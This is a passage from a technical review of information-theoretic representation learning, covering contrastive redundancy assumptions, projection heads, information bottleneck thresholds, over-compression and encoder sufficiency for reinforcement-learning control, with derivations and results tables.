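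Federici and colleagues tested their method on 749,647 photographs paired with tags added by users. A larger β greatly improved classification when few labels were available, but slightly reduced accuracy when all 10,000 labels were used. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to photographs and tags not being fully redundant.

Another test was to find photographs that match a drawing. The method scored 0.856 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.810 for the best earlier method. Each training pair was a drawing and a photograph from the same class, so the class labels ensured that the assumption held.

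Tsai and colleagues expected photographs and captions to violate the assumption. Their penalty still improved classification on this data, but the result was sensitive to the penalty's weight. In their experiments, the best weight made the penalty about a tenth the size of the main loss.

### One equation behind both positions

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* that nobody can guarantee that two views share all the information that various later tasks will need. For example, a video and its soundtrack may share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track a moving object.

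Both positions follow from one equation. Let z₁ be sufficient for v₂, so that I(v₁;v₂|z₁) = 0. The chain rule gives two ways to write the information that T and v₂ together add about v₁ once z₁ is known:

I(v₁;T|z₁) + I(v₁;v₂|z₁,T) = I(v₁;v₂|z₁) + I(v₁;T|v₂,z₁).

The first term on the right is zero. Because z₁ is computed from v₁ alone, the first term on the left equals I(v₁;T) − I(z₁;T), and the last term on the right equals I(v₁;T|v₂) − I(z₁;T|v₂). Rearranging gives the information about the task that the encoder loses:

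I(v₁;T) − I(z₁;T) = I(v₁;T|v₂) − I(z₁;T|v₂) − I(v₁;v₂|z₁,T).

The last two terms can only reduce the loss, so the loss is at most I(v₁;T|v₂). Tsai and colleagues prove this bound, showing that a sufficient encoder loses at most ε if the views are redundant to within ε.

Wang and colleagues consider the minimal sufficient representation z_min and assume that it has no unshared content, I(z_min;v₁|v₂) = 0. The second term on the right is then zero. If the third is zero as well, the result is their identity:

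I(v₁;T) = I(z_min;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂).

So the largest loss that Tsai and colleagues allow is the loss that Wang and colleagues predict. The two groups disagree about how large I(v₁;T|v₂) is in practice.

The three-bit example shows the identity at work. Suppose again that the views share the object and the lighting, while each has its own random position. Then z_min holds only the object and the lighting:

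| Task | Bits about it in v₁ | Bits in z_min | Bits v₁ adds once v₂ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Locate it in v₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Name and locate it | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, the first figure is the sum of the other two. Keeping only shared information loses the whole position bit and keeps the lighting bit, which none of these tasks needs. Tsai and colleagues call this unneeded shared information, I(v₁;v₂|T), the compression gap, and neither penalty can remove it. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) makes the same objection to treating the minimal sufficient representation as ideal, especially when the training images come from very different domains.

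The identity does not hold for every pair of views. If v₁ is a single bit and v₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, a sufficient encoder must keep the whole bit, so it loses nothing. Yet if the task T is to report that bit, I(v₁;T|v₂) is 0.47 bits. The assumption that z_min has no unshared content fails here because the shared information is not a separate part of v₁.

Another exception is a task that depends on both views together. Let T be whether the object is in the same position in v₁ and v₂. Then v₁ alone gives no information about T, but it gives 1 bit once v₂ is known, so the identity would read 0 = 0 + 1. The proof by Wang and colleagues drops the term I(v₁;v₂|z₁,T), but sufficiency alone does not make this term zero. It is zero if T depends on v₂ only through v₁, as it does for every task in the table.

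### From lost information to errors

For classification, Wang and colleagues use a known bound on the error rate P of the best possible classifier, with entropy in nats:

P ≤ 1 − e^(−H(T|z₁)).

Losing information about T raises H(T|z₁) and therefore this upper limit, but the error itself may not rise. In the first section's example, an event has probability 0.9, and a signal moves that probability to 0.8 or to 1. Discarding the signal raises the limit from 22% to 28%, but the error rate is 10% with or without it.

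A lower bound on error is stronger evidence of harm than an upper bound, because no classifier can do better. For a two-way task with error probability P, Fano's inequality requires the entropy of an event with probability P to be at least H(T|z₁). When the encoder has lost the position bit, H(T|z₁) is 1 bit, so P must be one half. The error bound of Tsai and colleagues is an upper bound, and it is never below 50%, even when ε is zero and a classifier with the full input makes no mistakes.

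For predicting a number, Wang and colleagues give an exact formula rather than a bound. If the prediction errors have a uniform, Laplace or Gaussian distribution, the smallest achievable mean squared error is proportional to e^(2H(T|z₁)), so each lost bit of information about T multiplies that error by four.

### Putting unshared information back

The remedy of Wang and colleagues adds a reward for information about the input:

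I(z₁;z₂) + λ I(z₁;v₁) + λ I(z₂;v₂).

One version trains a decoder to reconstruct each view from its representation, which raises a Barber–Agakov bound on the added terms. Another uses an InfoNCE bound, which avoids reconstruction and pushes the representations of different inputs apart.

They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and evaluated the encoder on CIFAR-10 and six other image sets. For comparison, they also trained it with the squared-distance penalty of Tsai and colleagues. These are linear evaluation accuracies in percent:

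| Image set | SimCLR | With penalty | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.76 | 85.86 | 85.78 |
| Textures | 29.52 | 30.15 | 33.67 |
| Handwritten digits | 97.03 | 96.71 | 97.99 |
| Clothing | 88.36 | 88.18 | 90.31 |
| Birds | 8.87 | 8.66 | 10.89 |
| Flowers | 42.81 | 43.22 | 54.16 |
| Traffic signs | 92.41 | 92.13 | 95.84 |

Reconstruction made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 itself but added 11.35 points on flowers. Colour distortion was one of the alterations used to make the views, and colour helps identify flowers. The InfoNCE version gave a similar result on flowers, 54.10%. When the encoder was trained on ImageNet instead, reconstruction raised accuracy on flowers only from 93.52% to 94.53%, so the large gain may depend on a small training set with little variety.

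The penalty changed no result by more than 0.63 points. Results with the multi-view information bottleneck penalty were also within 0.63 points of those from SimCLR with the same added noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that contrastive training had already removed most of the unshared information. This is plausible, because InfoNCE already rewards partners for having similar outputs. But they chose each penalty's weight for its accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the test provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

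As training went from 100 to 600 passes over the data, plain SimCLR kept improving on CIFAR-10, but its average accuracy on the other datasets fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the encoder getting closer to minimal sufficiency. Their experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as the outputs gradually occupying fewer dimensions, which Wu and colleagues observed in very long SimCLR runs.

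As the reconstruction weight λ rose from 0.001 to 10, accuracy first increased and then declined, though it stayed above plain SimCLR. It probably declined because a strong reward for reconstruction also brings in details that no task needs.

### Gains from removing information

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning*, report gains from removal. Their method, SuperInfo, adds two terms to SimCLR. One penalises an upper bound on I(v₁;z₁), the total information about the view, by pulling the distribution of outputs for every image towards the same Gaussian. The other rewards I(v₁;z₂), how well one view's representation predicts the other view. They also trained encoders with each term alone:

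| Image set | SimCLR | Removal only | Prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.70 | 86.29 | 86.51 | 86.38 |
| Textures | 29.52 | 32.69 | 34.47 | 34.86 |
| Birds | 8.87 | 9.89 | 11.88 | 12.16 |
| Flowers | 42.81 | 50.17 | 53.19 | 53.79 |
| Traffic signs | 92.41 | 94.13 | 95.64 | 96.06 |

Most of the gain comes from the prediction term. As written, this term rewards only shared information, because I(v₁;z₂) cannot exceed I(v₁;v₂), although Yu and colleagues say it retains unshared information that tasks need. Their printed algorithm, however, reconstructs each view from that view's own features, as Wang and colleagues do. That would explain why the two methods score so similarly on flowers.

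The removal term is harder to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, because it alone added more than 7 points on flowers. The two penalties work differently, and neither paper measured how much unshared information its encoders kept. The gain may come from another effect of pulling all outputs towards one Gaussian.

Much of the remaining conflict is between results obtained under different conditions. In experiments by Federici and colleagues, removing unshared information helped most when labels were scarce, because a classifier trained on few examples is easily misled by irrelevant detail. Wang and colleagues found that reconstruction helped most on image sets unlike the training data. They acknowledge that unshared information may not matter for tasks on the training set, and that a later task may require more labels if it is added.

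A direct test would be to measure the disputed quantity for each task:

I(v₁;T|v₂) = H(T|v₂) − H(T|v₁,v₂).

The difference in average logarithmic loss between a classifier that predicts T from v₂ alone and one that uses both views would estimate how much information v₁ adds about T. The estimate would be imperfect, but because labels have little entropy, it would avoid the worst problems of measuring information between images. If the value is close to zero, discarding what v₁ doesn't share with v₂ is safe for that task. If it is large, an encoder that keeps only shared information will usually lose something useful, though exploiting that information would require enough labels.

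### Why the layer before the loss keeps more

A projection head partly protects most contrastive encoders from over-compression. It is a small network that designers place between the encoder and the loss function during training and discard afterwards. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, reports that features taken before the head gave accuracy more than 10 percentage points higher than features taken after it. The features from before the head also retained much more information about which alterations had been applied to the image. The paper conjectures that the head removes information such as colour and orientation, which allows the encoder to retain it.

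Let h be the features before the head and z its output. Since z is computed from h, the extra information in h about a task is

I(h;T) − I(z;T) = I(h;T|z) ≤ H(h|z).

In the three-bit example, h can hold all three bits while z holds only the object and the lighting. H(h|z) is then 1 bit, the position. The head lets the encoder keep the position without increasing the loss, but the loss does not require it to.

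Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that the head should filter out more than it usually does. With R as the training target, they prove that

I(h;T) ≥ I(R;T) + I(h;R) − I(h;z).

They conclude that reducing I(h;z) should improve the features. But in their model R depends on h only through z, so I(h;R) cannot exceed I(h;z), and the right-hand side of their bound is therefore at most I(R;T). The data-processing inequality already guarantees that I(h;T) is at least I(R;T) for any head. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a narrower head improves the features, and the support for that claim comes from experiments.

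On CIFAR-100, ordinary SimCLR was 58.12% accurate under linear evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues narrowed the head in three ways:

| Change to the head | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Penalty on an estimate of I(h;z) | 59.38 |
| Each output rounded to one of 30 values | 60.16 |
| Only the most active 0.1% of units in a hidden layer kept | 61.99 |

For all three methods, accuracy rose and then fell as the restriction became tighter. The evaluation used the same image sets as the training, so it doesn't show whether the features also improved for unrelated tasks.

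The design of the head affects how much protection it gives. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) shows that a linear head with few output dimensions leads training to prune directions in h that the head ignores, and that this helps explain why nonlinear heads work better. Even a nonlinear head doesn't protect everything. Wang and colleagues evaluated features taken before the head, and reconstruction still added 11 points on flowers.

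### Information in one modality, or only in both

The assumption of redundancy is less plausible for different modalities, such as pictures, speech and force-sensor readings, than for two crops of one image. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Factorized Contrastive Learning* that medical and robotic sensors often provide information that other modalities lack.

A framework called partial information decomposition divides what two modalities X₁ and X₂ reveal about a task into four parts that are never negative:

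I(X₁,X₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is redundant information, which either modality provides. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one modality, and S, called synergy, is available only from both together. The framework also requires I(X₁;T) = R + U₁ and I(X₂;T) = R + U₂. As *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) notes, three equations do not determine four unknowns, so a further definition is usually needed. The three-bit example is simple enough not to need one:

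| Task | Bits in X₁ alone | Bits in X₂ alone | Bits in both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |
| Locate the object in X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique |
| Say whether the positions match | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergy |

An encoder that keeps only shared information can do the first task but not the others. The third task requires each encoder to keep its own position, although neither position is informative by itself.

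FactorCL, the method of Liang and colleagues, trains separate representations for shared and unique information. It maximizes lower bounds on the information it should keep and minimizes upper bounds on the information it should remove. When labels are missing, it uses an altered copy of each input instead. It measures unique information as I(X₁;T|X₂), which equals U₁ + S, so it counts synergy as unique information.

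Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, criticise the choice of alterations that FactorCL needs. If a caption mentions a yellow flower, for example, distorting the colours of the picture destroys information that the two modalities share. Their own method, CoMM, combines the modalities into one representation before applying the loss:

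1. Alter the whole input, such as a picture and its caption, in two different ways.
2. Encode each altered version, with both modalities together, as a single vector.
3. Use InfoNCE to match the two vectors.
4. Also match each modality's vector, computed with the other modality masked, to the combined vectors.

If the alterations change only the lighting, the two combined inputs still share the object and both positions. An encoder that keeps everything shared can then do all three tasks in the table. Dufumier and colleagues tested this with pairs of artificial images that varied in shape, texture and colour, and controlled which features each pair shared. Of the methods they compared, only CoMM captured redundant, unique and synergistic information.

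CoMM still assumes redundancy, but between altered copies of the input instead of between modalities. If X is the combined input, X′ its altered copy and T the task label, the assumption is I(X;X′) = I(X;T). The two amounts of information can be equal even if they concern different things. If X′ preserves only 1 bit about the lighting, and the task needs 1 unrelated bit to name the object, the equation holds but the encoder learns nothing useful for the task. No single set of alterations can satisfy the equation for two tasks that need different amounts of information.

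Work in 2026 has concentrated on synergy. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an argument that CoMM captures too little of it. *SynCo* (2026) and *InfMasking* (2026) both start from CoMM's theory and try to capture more. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a way to find out from training losses whether synergy matters. If L is the initial loss, L₁ and L₂ the final losses with one modality each, and L₁₂ the final loss with both, then

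S − R = L₁ + L₂ − L₁₂ − L.

For the matching-positions task, this is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit. The paper hypothesises that unpaired data can help a model learn redundant and unique information but not synergy.

Keeping more of each modality has its own cost. Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, argue that methods designed to preserve everything also preserve irrelevant detail. Their system, S3, divides its encoders into many small subnetworks called experts. It first trains them to retain the content of each modality and to align what the modalities share. It then uses task labels to train a router that selects experts for each input, and finally prunes the selections with the lowest scores. These are accuracies in percent on four sets of video clips with speech:

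| Method | Sentiment (MOSEI) | Sentiment (MOSI) | Humour | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style contrastive training | 76.87 | 64.24 | 62.73 | 56.04 |
| FactorCL embeddings | 71.80 | 62.97 | 63.29 | 56.76 |
| S3 before selection | 75.78 | 63.56 | 63.61 | 58.70 |
| S3 with selection | 77.36 | 64.29 | 63.52 | 61.59 |
| S3 with selection and pruning | 77.95 | 66.13 | 64.87 | 62.56 |

Liang and colleagues reported that FactorCL achieved the best results to date on six benchmarks, but here it did worse than ordinary contrastive training on both sentiment sets. Before selection, S3 also trailed on sentiment but led on humour and sarcasm. The sarcasm results for the first two methods varied by more than four points between runs, so their differences there mean little.

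Selection and pruning gave S3 the highest accuracy on all four datasets by discarding information only after the task was known. However, the comparison gives S3 an advantage, because its router was trained on task labels, while the other methods used labels only to train the final linear classifier. The last row also reports the best of nine pruning levels for each dataset. On MOSEI, accuracy peaked when S3 kept half of the selections and fell to 77.01% when it kept a tenth.

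## What happens when a penalty on information is too strong?

The information bottleneck maximises I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), so it penalises everything the representation Z contains about the input X, including the information needed to predict the target Y. A narrower penalty, which applies only to information that two views don't share, does not penalise the information they share.

For photographs, both terms need bounds. The Barber–Agakov bound, with a classifier as the decoder, gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y), and the penalty needs an upper bound.

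### An upper bound on the information in a code

Suppose the encoder is random, so each input x gives a distribution p(z|x) over outputs. Let p(z) be the average of these distributions over all inputs. Mutual information is the average divergence between the two:

I(X;Z) = E_x[ D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ].

The encoder supplies p(z|x), but p(z) is an average over every possible photograph. Replacing it with a fixed distribution q(z) can only increase the result:

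E_x[ D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ] = I(X;Z) + D( p(z) ‖ q(z) ) ≥ I(X;Z).

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, combined this bound with a prediction loss. Training minimises

−E[ log q(y|z) ] + β E_x[ D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ],

where q(y|z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of z, and q(z) is a standard normal distribution. The penalty for one dimension is then

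½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every input, the dimension is pure noise.

The bound exceeds I(X;Z) by D(p(z) ‖ q(z)), so the penalty depends on the distribution of the code as well as on how much information it carries. Suppose the input is one bit, dog or cat with equal probability, and the task is to report which. If the penalty used I(X;Z) itself, keeping the whole bit would be best for every β below 1, because it gives an objective of 1 − β.

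If the encoder outputs one number, with mean m for dogs and −m for cats and standard deviation σ, the distribution p(z) has two peaks, which a single normal curve fits badly. When m = 3σ, Z carries 0.995 bit, but the penalty term is 1.66 bits even at the scale that minimizes it. At β = 0.5, the best encoder of this form has m = 0.87 and σ = 0.5. Its penalty term is 1 bit, but it carries only about 0.85 bit, and a classifier using it is wrong 4% of the time. The loose bound makes an otherwise harmless penalty harmful. A q(z) with two peaks could avoid most of this loss.

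Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits with a 256-dimensional code. The error rate on new digits was 1.13% at β = 0.001 and 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the penalty term was roughly 10 to 100 bits, although a choice among ten digits needs at most 3.3 bits.

Above β ≈ 0.01, the error rose sharply and the information fell below those 3.3 bits. An exact penalty would not cause this. If the picture determines the digit, a code containing only the digit achieves an objective of (1 − β) H(Y), the maximum for any β below 1. The collapse must therefore come from the loose bound, the choice of networks or the optimisation.

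### A threshold for each component

A tight bound does not remove the danger, as the Gaussian case shows. Let X and Y be standard normal variables with correlation ρ, so that I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). The best encoder adds Gaussian noise to X. Let t be the squared correlation between Z and X, which falls towards 0 as the noise grows. Then

I(X;Z) = −½ log₂(1 − t), and I(Z;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²t).

When t is small, each extra bit about X brings about ρ² bits about Y, and this return falls as t increases. If β is at least ρ², the penalty outweighs the gain at every t, so the best choice is t = 0. If β is smaller, setting the derivative to zero gives

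t = (ρ² − β) / (ρ²(1 − β)).

Substituting this into I(Z;Y) gives

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) − ½ log₂( 1/(1 − β) ).

Every surviving component therefore loses the same number of bits, whatever its correlation, and a component with no more than that number of bits disappears. Suppose an input has two independent components, each related to its own part of the target. One has ρ = 0.9 and carries 1.20 bits, and the other has ρ = 0.3 and carries 0.07 bit:

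| β | Bits kept from the strong component | Bits kept from the weak component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 0.061 |
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.031 |
| 0.08 | 1.14 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.81 or more | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.2, the strong component loses 0.16 bit and the weak one vanishes. Z is Gaussian here and can match q(z) exactly after rescaling, so the variational bound is tight. The weak component therefore vanishes because of the trade-off itself, not because the bound is loose.

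*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) proved the general result for any number of dimensions. (Its β is the reciprocal of the one here.) As the penalty weakens, components enter the code one at a time, starting with the most strongly correlated. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) relates this to the slope of the curve of relevant information against encoded information, which starts at ρ² for each component. In the example, the weak component enters only after the encoder has used 2.7 bits on the strong one. Until then, encoding more detail about the strong component adds more relevant information per bit.

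*Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) finds the same critical values with two other families of information measures, so the thresholds aren't specific to Shannon's measure. Non-Gaussian data also have thresholds. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) shows that each transition adds the nonlinear component with the highest remaining correlation between input and target. In one example from *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), the model learns nothing once β, in the convention used here, exceeds about 0.31.

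### When the weak component matters

Losing the weak component may hardly matter for the training target, because even the full input reduces the mean squared error in predicting the weak part of the target by only 9%.

Eighteen weak components, each related to a different part of the target, together carry 1.22 bits, slightly more than the strong component, but all eighteen disappear when β reaches 0.09. If weak inputs are related to the same part of the target, the threshold applies to their combination. For example, nine independent inputs that each have a correlation of 0.3 with one number combine into a component with a correlation of 0.9, which remains at β = 0.2.

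A later task may also depend on the weak component much more than the training task did. If the later task is to report that component, an encoder trained at β = 0.2 makes it impossible to do better than guessing.

The threshold depends on how reliably the input predicts the target, not directly on the number of bits. An event that happens once in a thousand cases has an entropy of only 0.011 bit, but if the input identifies it with certainty, an exact penalty preserves it for any β below 1. Weak evidence, such as a symptom that slightly raises the probability of a serious disease, is more easily lost. If a test is cheap and a missed diagnosis is harmful, even that small increase may justify the test.

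### Labels can over-compress without a penalty

Training on labels rewards an encoder only for information that helps predict those labels. In *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested what happens to the other information. They trained a standard image network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, without an explicit information penalty. After each pass through the data, they froze a copy of the network and trained a new classifier on its features for two other image sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10.

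Retrieval and clustering of the CIFAR-100 test images improved throughout training, but accuracy on the other two image sets peaked midway through and then fell. The pattern was similar with four network designs and six target image sets. Estimates of I(X;Z) and of the information about the target labels also fell late in training.

The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence than the mutual-information estimates, which came from MINE. The network is deterministic with continuous outputs, so its true mutual information with a continuous input is generally infinite, and a falling estimate may only show that the images have become harder for a critic to tell apart. Even the accuracy results don't prove that the information is gone, because the information may only have become harder for a new classifier to extract.

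Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, studied a more specific loss. A classifier trained only on X-rays never needs to record that an image is an X-ray, because every training image is one. Yang and colleagues divide the input into class features x_c and domain features x_d, which are independent of each other. They prove that a minimal sufficient representation has I(x_d;Z) = 0. The main step is

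I(X;Z) = I(x_c;Z) + I(x_d;Z|x_c) ≥ I(x_c;Z) + I(x_d;Z).

Domain features therefore add to the penalty without helping to predict the training labels, so the best encoder drops them.

The cost appears when the system has to recognise that an image doesn't belong to any class it knows. In one test, models trained on medical images had to detect handwritten digits as foreign. With the threshold at a 95% true-positive rate, the false-positive rate was still 53%. The researchers also compared a network fine-tuned on each narrow domain with frozen features from DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without labels. These are false-positive rates in percent, so lower is better:

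| Features | Images from another domain | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet | 38.9 | 61.8 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.9 | 79.7 |

Neither set of features was good at both tasks, so Yang and colleagues used both sets. A filter first uses DINOv2 features to compare each image with its 50 nearest neighbours among the training images, and rejects the image if it is too far from them. A detector then uses the fine-tuned features to look for new classes among the remaining images.

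The theorem assumes full compression, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. It also averages over training images, so it doesn't determine how a network responds to an image from another source. Good detection shows that a representation contains domain information, but detection can also be poor because the detector fails to use that information. The models compared in the table differ in network and earlier training as well as fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

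### Indiscriminate and selective compression

The evidence from concept bottleneck models is more mixed. These models first predict concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from the concepts alone. The concept scores can leak unrelated information about the image, which makes them less trustworthy as explanations. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on I(X;C), where C is the set of concept scores.

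With one common design, the penalty raised accuracy on bird species from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered a leakage score from 4.69 to 2.01. On a set of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Results on a set of animals were mixed, and some designs lost accuracy.

In some cases, the models without the penalty had less estimated information about the image than the penalised ones, and also less about the label. Galliamov and colleagues think that the plain models over-compress, and they warn against minimising I(X;Z) indiscriminately. Their own objective helps to explain this unexpected result. Written with Z as the layer before the concepts, it maximises

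I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C).

Since C depends on X only through Z, I(Z;C) is at least I(X;C). With β = 0.5, the first and last terms together are at least ½ I(X;C), so the objective as a whole still rewards information about the image. The experiment supports selective compression but doesn't show that a stronger penalty would have worked.

### Adding a lower bound to prevent over-compression

Some methods reward I(X;Z) instead of penalizing it. Cui and colleagues did this with contrastive temporal coding, which trains a classifier, saves a copy, and then continues training with an InfoNCE loss that matches each image's new features to its saved ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 79.3% to 80.1%. When they trained the encoder on ImageNet and froze it, accuracy at classifying 200 kinds of bird rose from 62.5% to 63.7%.

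*Representation Learning with Conditional Information Flow Maximization* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) trains text representations by maximising I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z). It encodes the same text twice with different dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and uses the two results, Z and Z′, as a positive pair. The data-processing inequality gives I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Z′), so InfoNCE provides a lower bound on I(X;Z). A further term makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. With the language model RoBERTa, the method improved average results over ordinary training by 3.8% on ten classification tasks and by 1.9% on three regression tasks.

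InfoMTL extends this approach to several tasks that share an encoder. Hu, Wei and colleagues, in *An Information-theoretic Multi-task Representation Learning Framework for Natural Language Understanding*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, argue that information irrelevant to one task may be necessary for another. The person or policy that a message mentions matters for detecting its stance, but may not matter for detecting emotion. InfoMTL therefore rewards information in the shared representation Z and penalises it only in the output Z_t for each task t:

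Σ_t [ I(Z_t;Y_t) − β I(X;Z_t) ] + α I(X;Z).

In the three-bit example, Z could hold both object and position, while the naming output keeps only the object and the locating output keeps only the position. The penalty uses the same upper bound as the variational information bottleneck.

The researchers compared InfoMTL with 12 other methods on six tasks, including the detection of irony, hate speech and emotion. These are average scores over three runs, with either BERT or RoBERTa as the shared encoder:

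| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every task | 65.62 | 66.17 |
| MT-VIB, which compresses the shared representation | 65.80 | 67.14 |
| Best of the other baselines | 66.97 | 67.42 |
| InfoMTL | 67.51 | 68.50 |

With RoBERTa, InfoMTL scored 2.33 points higher than equal weighting, but only 1.08 higher than the best alternative. MT-VIB also beat equal weighting, so compressing the shared representation did not reduce the average score. The table is therefore better evidence that InfoMTL as a whole works than that it works by correcting over-compression.

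A lower bound on I(X;Z) also can't ensure that the encoder keeps a particular weak component of the input. An encoder may distinguish the texts in a batch by topic and still discard a faint sign of irony.

### How many dimensions does a task need?

Giving a code too few dimensions can also over-compress it. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, divided a fixed number of dimensions among the layers of a generative image model. When the layers had 202, 20 and 2 dimensions, images reconstructed from the top layer contained almost nothing recognisable. The reconstructions became more detailed as the top layer's share increased.

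In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) estimate how many dimensions are enough to keep the information relevant to a task. They compress a predictor X and its target Y to k dimensions each, then use InfoNCE to estimate the mutual information between the compressed versions. The task-relevant dimension is the smallest k beyond which the estimate stops rising.

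The critic can distort the answer. A separable critic scores a pair by the inner product of two k-dimensional vectors. For one Gaussian pair with correlation ρ, the ideal score is, up to a constant,

( ρxy − ½ρ²(x² + y²) ) / (1 − ρ²).

One dimension can supply the product xy, but the squared terms need another. Writing them as a(x) + b(y), the second dimension can approximate them for a large number λ:

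(λ + a/λ)(λ + b/λ) = λ² + a + b + ab/λ².

The constant λ² does not affect InfoNCE, and the last term becomes negligible. The separable critic therefore needs two dimensions to represent a one-dimensional relationship. In the experiments, Gaussian data with four shared dimensions appeared to have five. The error was much larger for data with one shared dimension and eight separate clusters.

Gulati and colleagues instead feed both k-dimensional vectors into a small network, which computes the score. This hybrid critic keeps the limit on dimensions but can combine the vectors nonlinearly, and it gave the correct answer in both cases. The added flexibility helps here, where the goal is to count dimensions, but Tschannen and colleagues found that training an encoder with a more flexible critic produced worse features for linear classifiers.

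To avoid training a separate model for every k, they train one with more dimensions than necessary, such as 64. They compute the covariances between the dimensions of the two encoded views and take the singular values σᵢ of the resulting matrix, which measure the strength of each shared direction. The estimate is the participation ratio,

d = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ².

Four equal singular values give 4. On videos, with two past frames as X and two future frames as Y, the method found two dimensions for a single pendulum and four for a double pendulum, which match the number of angles and angular velocities in each system.

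A low estimate does not make it safe to discard the weaker directions. Singular values of 0.9 and 0.3 give a participation ratio of 1.6, so the weaker direction adds only 0.6 of a dimension. Gulati and colleagues found that the method fails when there is too little information per dimension or too few samples. The estimate also applies only to the chosen pair. For example, predicting a pendulum's next position does not require its colour.

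### Choosing β

For photographs, nobody knows the correlations that would set the thresholds, or how loose the upper bound is. The training task alone is a poor guide. In the Gaussian example, losing the weak component removes about 5% of the information about the target, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. Galliamov and colleagues tried six weights on one model, and the results were inconclusive. The following procedure looks for the losses directly:

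1. Before training, list the factors that later users may need, such as position, lighting or type of camera, and label them on some of the data. Set aside several tasks that differ from the training task, and keep one of them for a final check.
2. Start with a code larger than the estimated task-relevant dimension. Train encoders at β = 0 and at a series of values spaced by factors of ten, with several random seeds for each. Repeat the most promising values with other code sizes.
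3. At each β, record the prediction loss on new data and the penalty term for each dimension. A dimension whose penalty is close to zero carries almost no information.
4. Freeze each encoder, then train linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict the known factors. Test the held-out tasks with both few and many labels, because compression may help when labels are scarce and do harm when they are plentiful.
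5. Where the accuracy for a factor drops suddenly, add more values of β to locate the threshold. Reject values that lose a necessary factor, even if the training task improves.
6. Among the remaining values, choose a positive β only if it improves accuracy, robustness or storage cost enough to matter. Check the choice on the task kept in reserve.

If no single β preserves enough information for every task, the designer can keep a broad shared representation and compress it separately for each task, as InfoMTL does. The designer can instead keep a second representation for information that the first one discards, as Yang and colleagues do with their domain filter.

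## Which mutual-information objectives keep enough for control?

A robot or a game-playing program has to choose actions, so its encoder must preserve the differences between situations that call for different choices. In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy maximises the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. The Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so the best action in each state has the highest Q-value.

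An encoder φ can merge two states by giving them the same representation. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define two standards for when this is safe:

- φ is sufficient for the optimal policy if it merges s₁ and s₂ only when π*(a|s₁) = π*(a|s₂) for every action.
- φ is sufficient for the optimal Q-function if it merges them only when Q*(s₁,a) = Q*(s₂,a) for every action.

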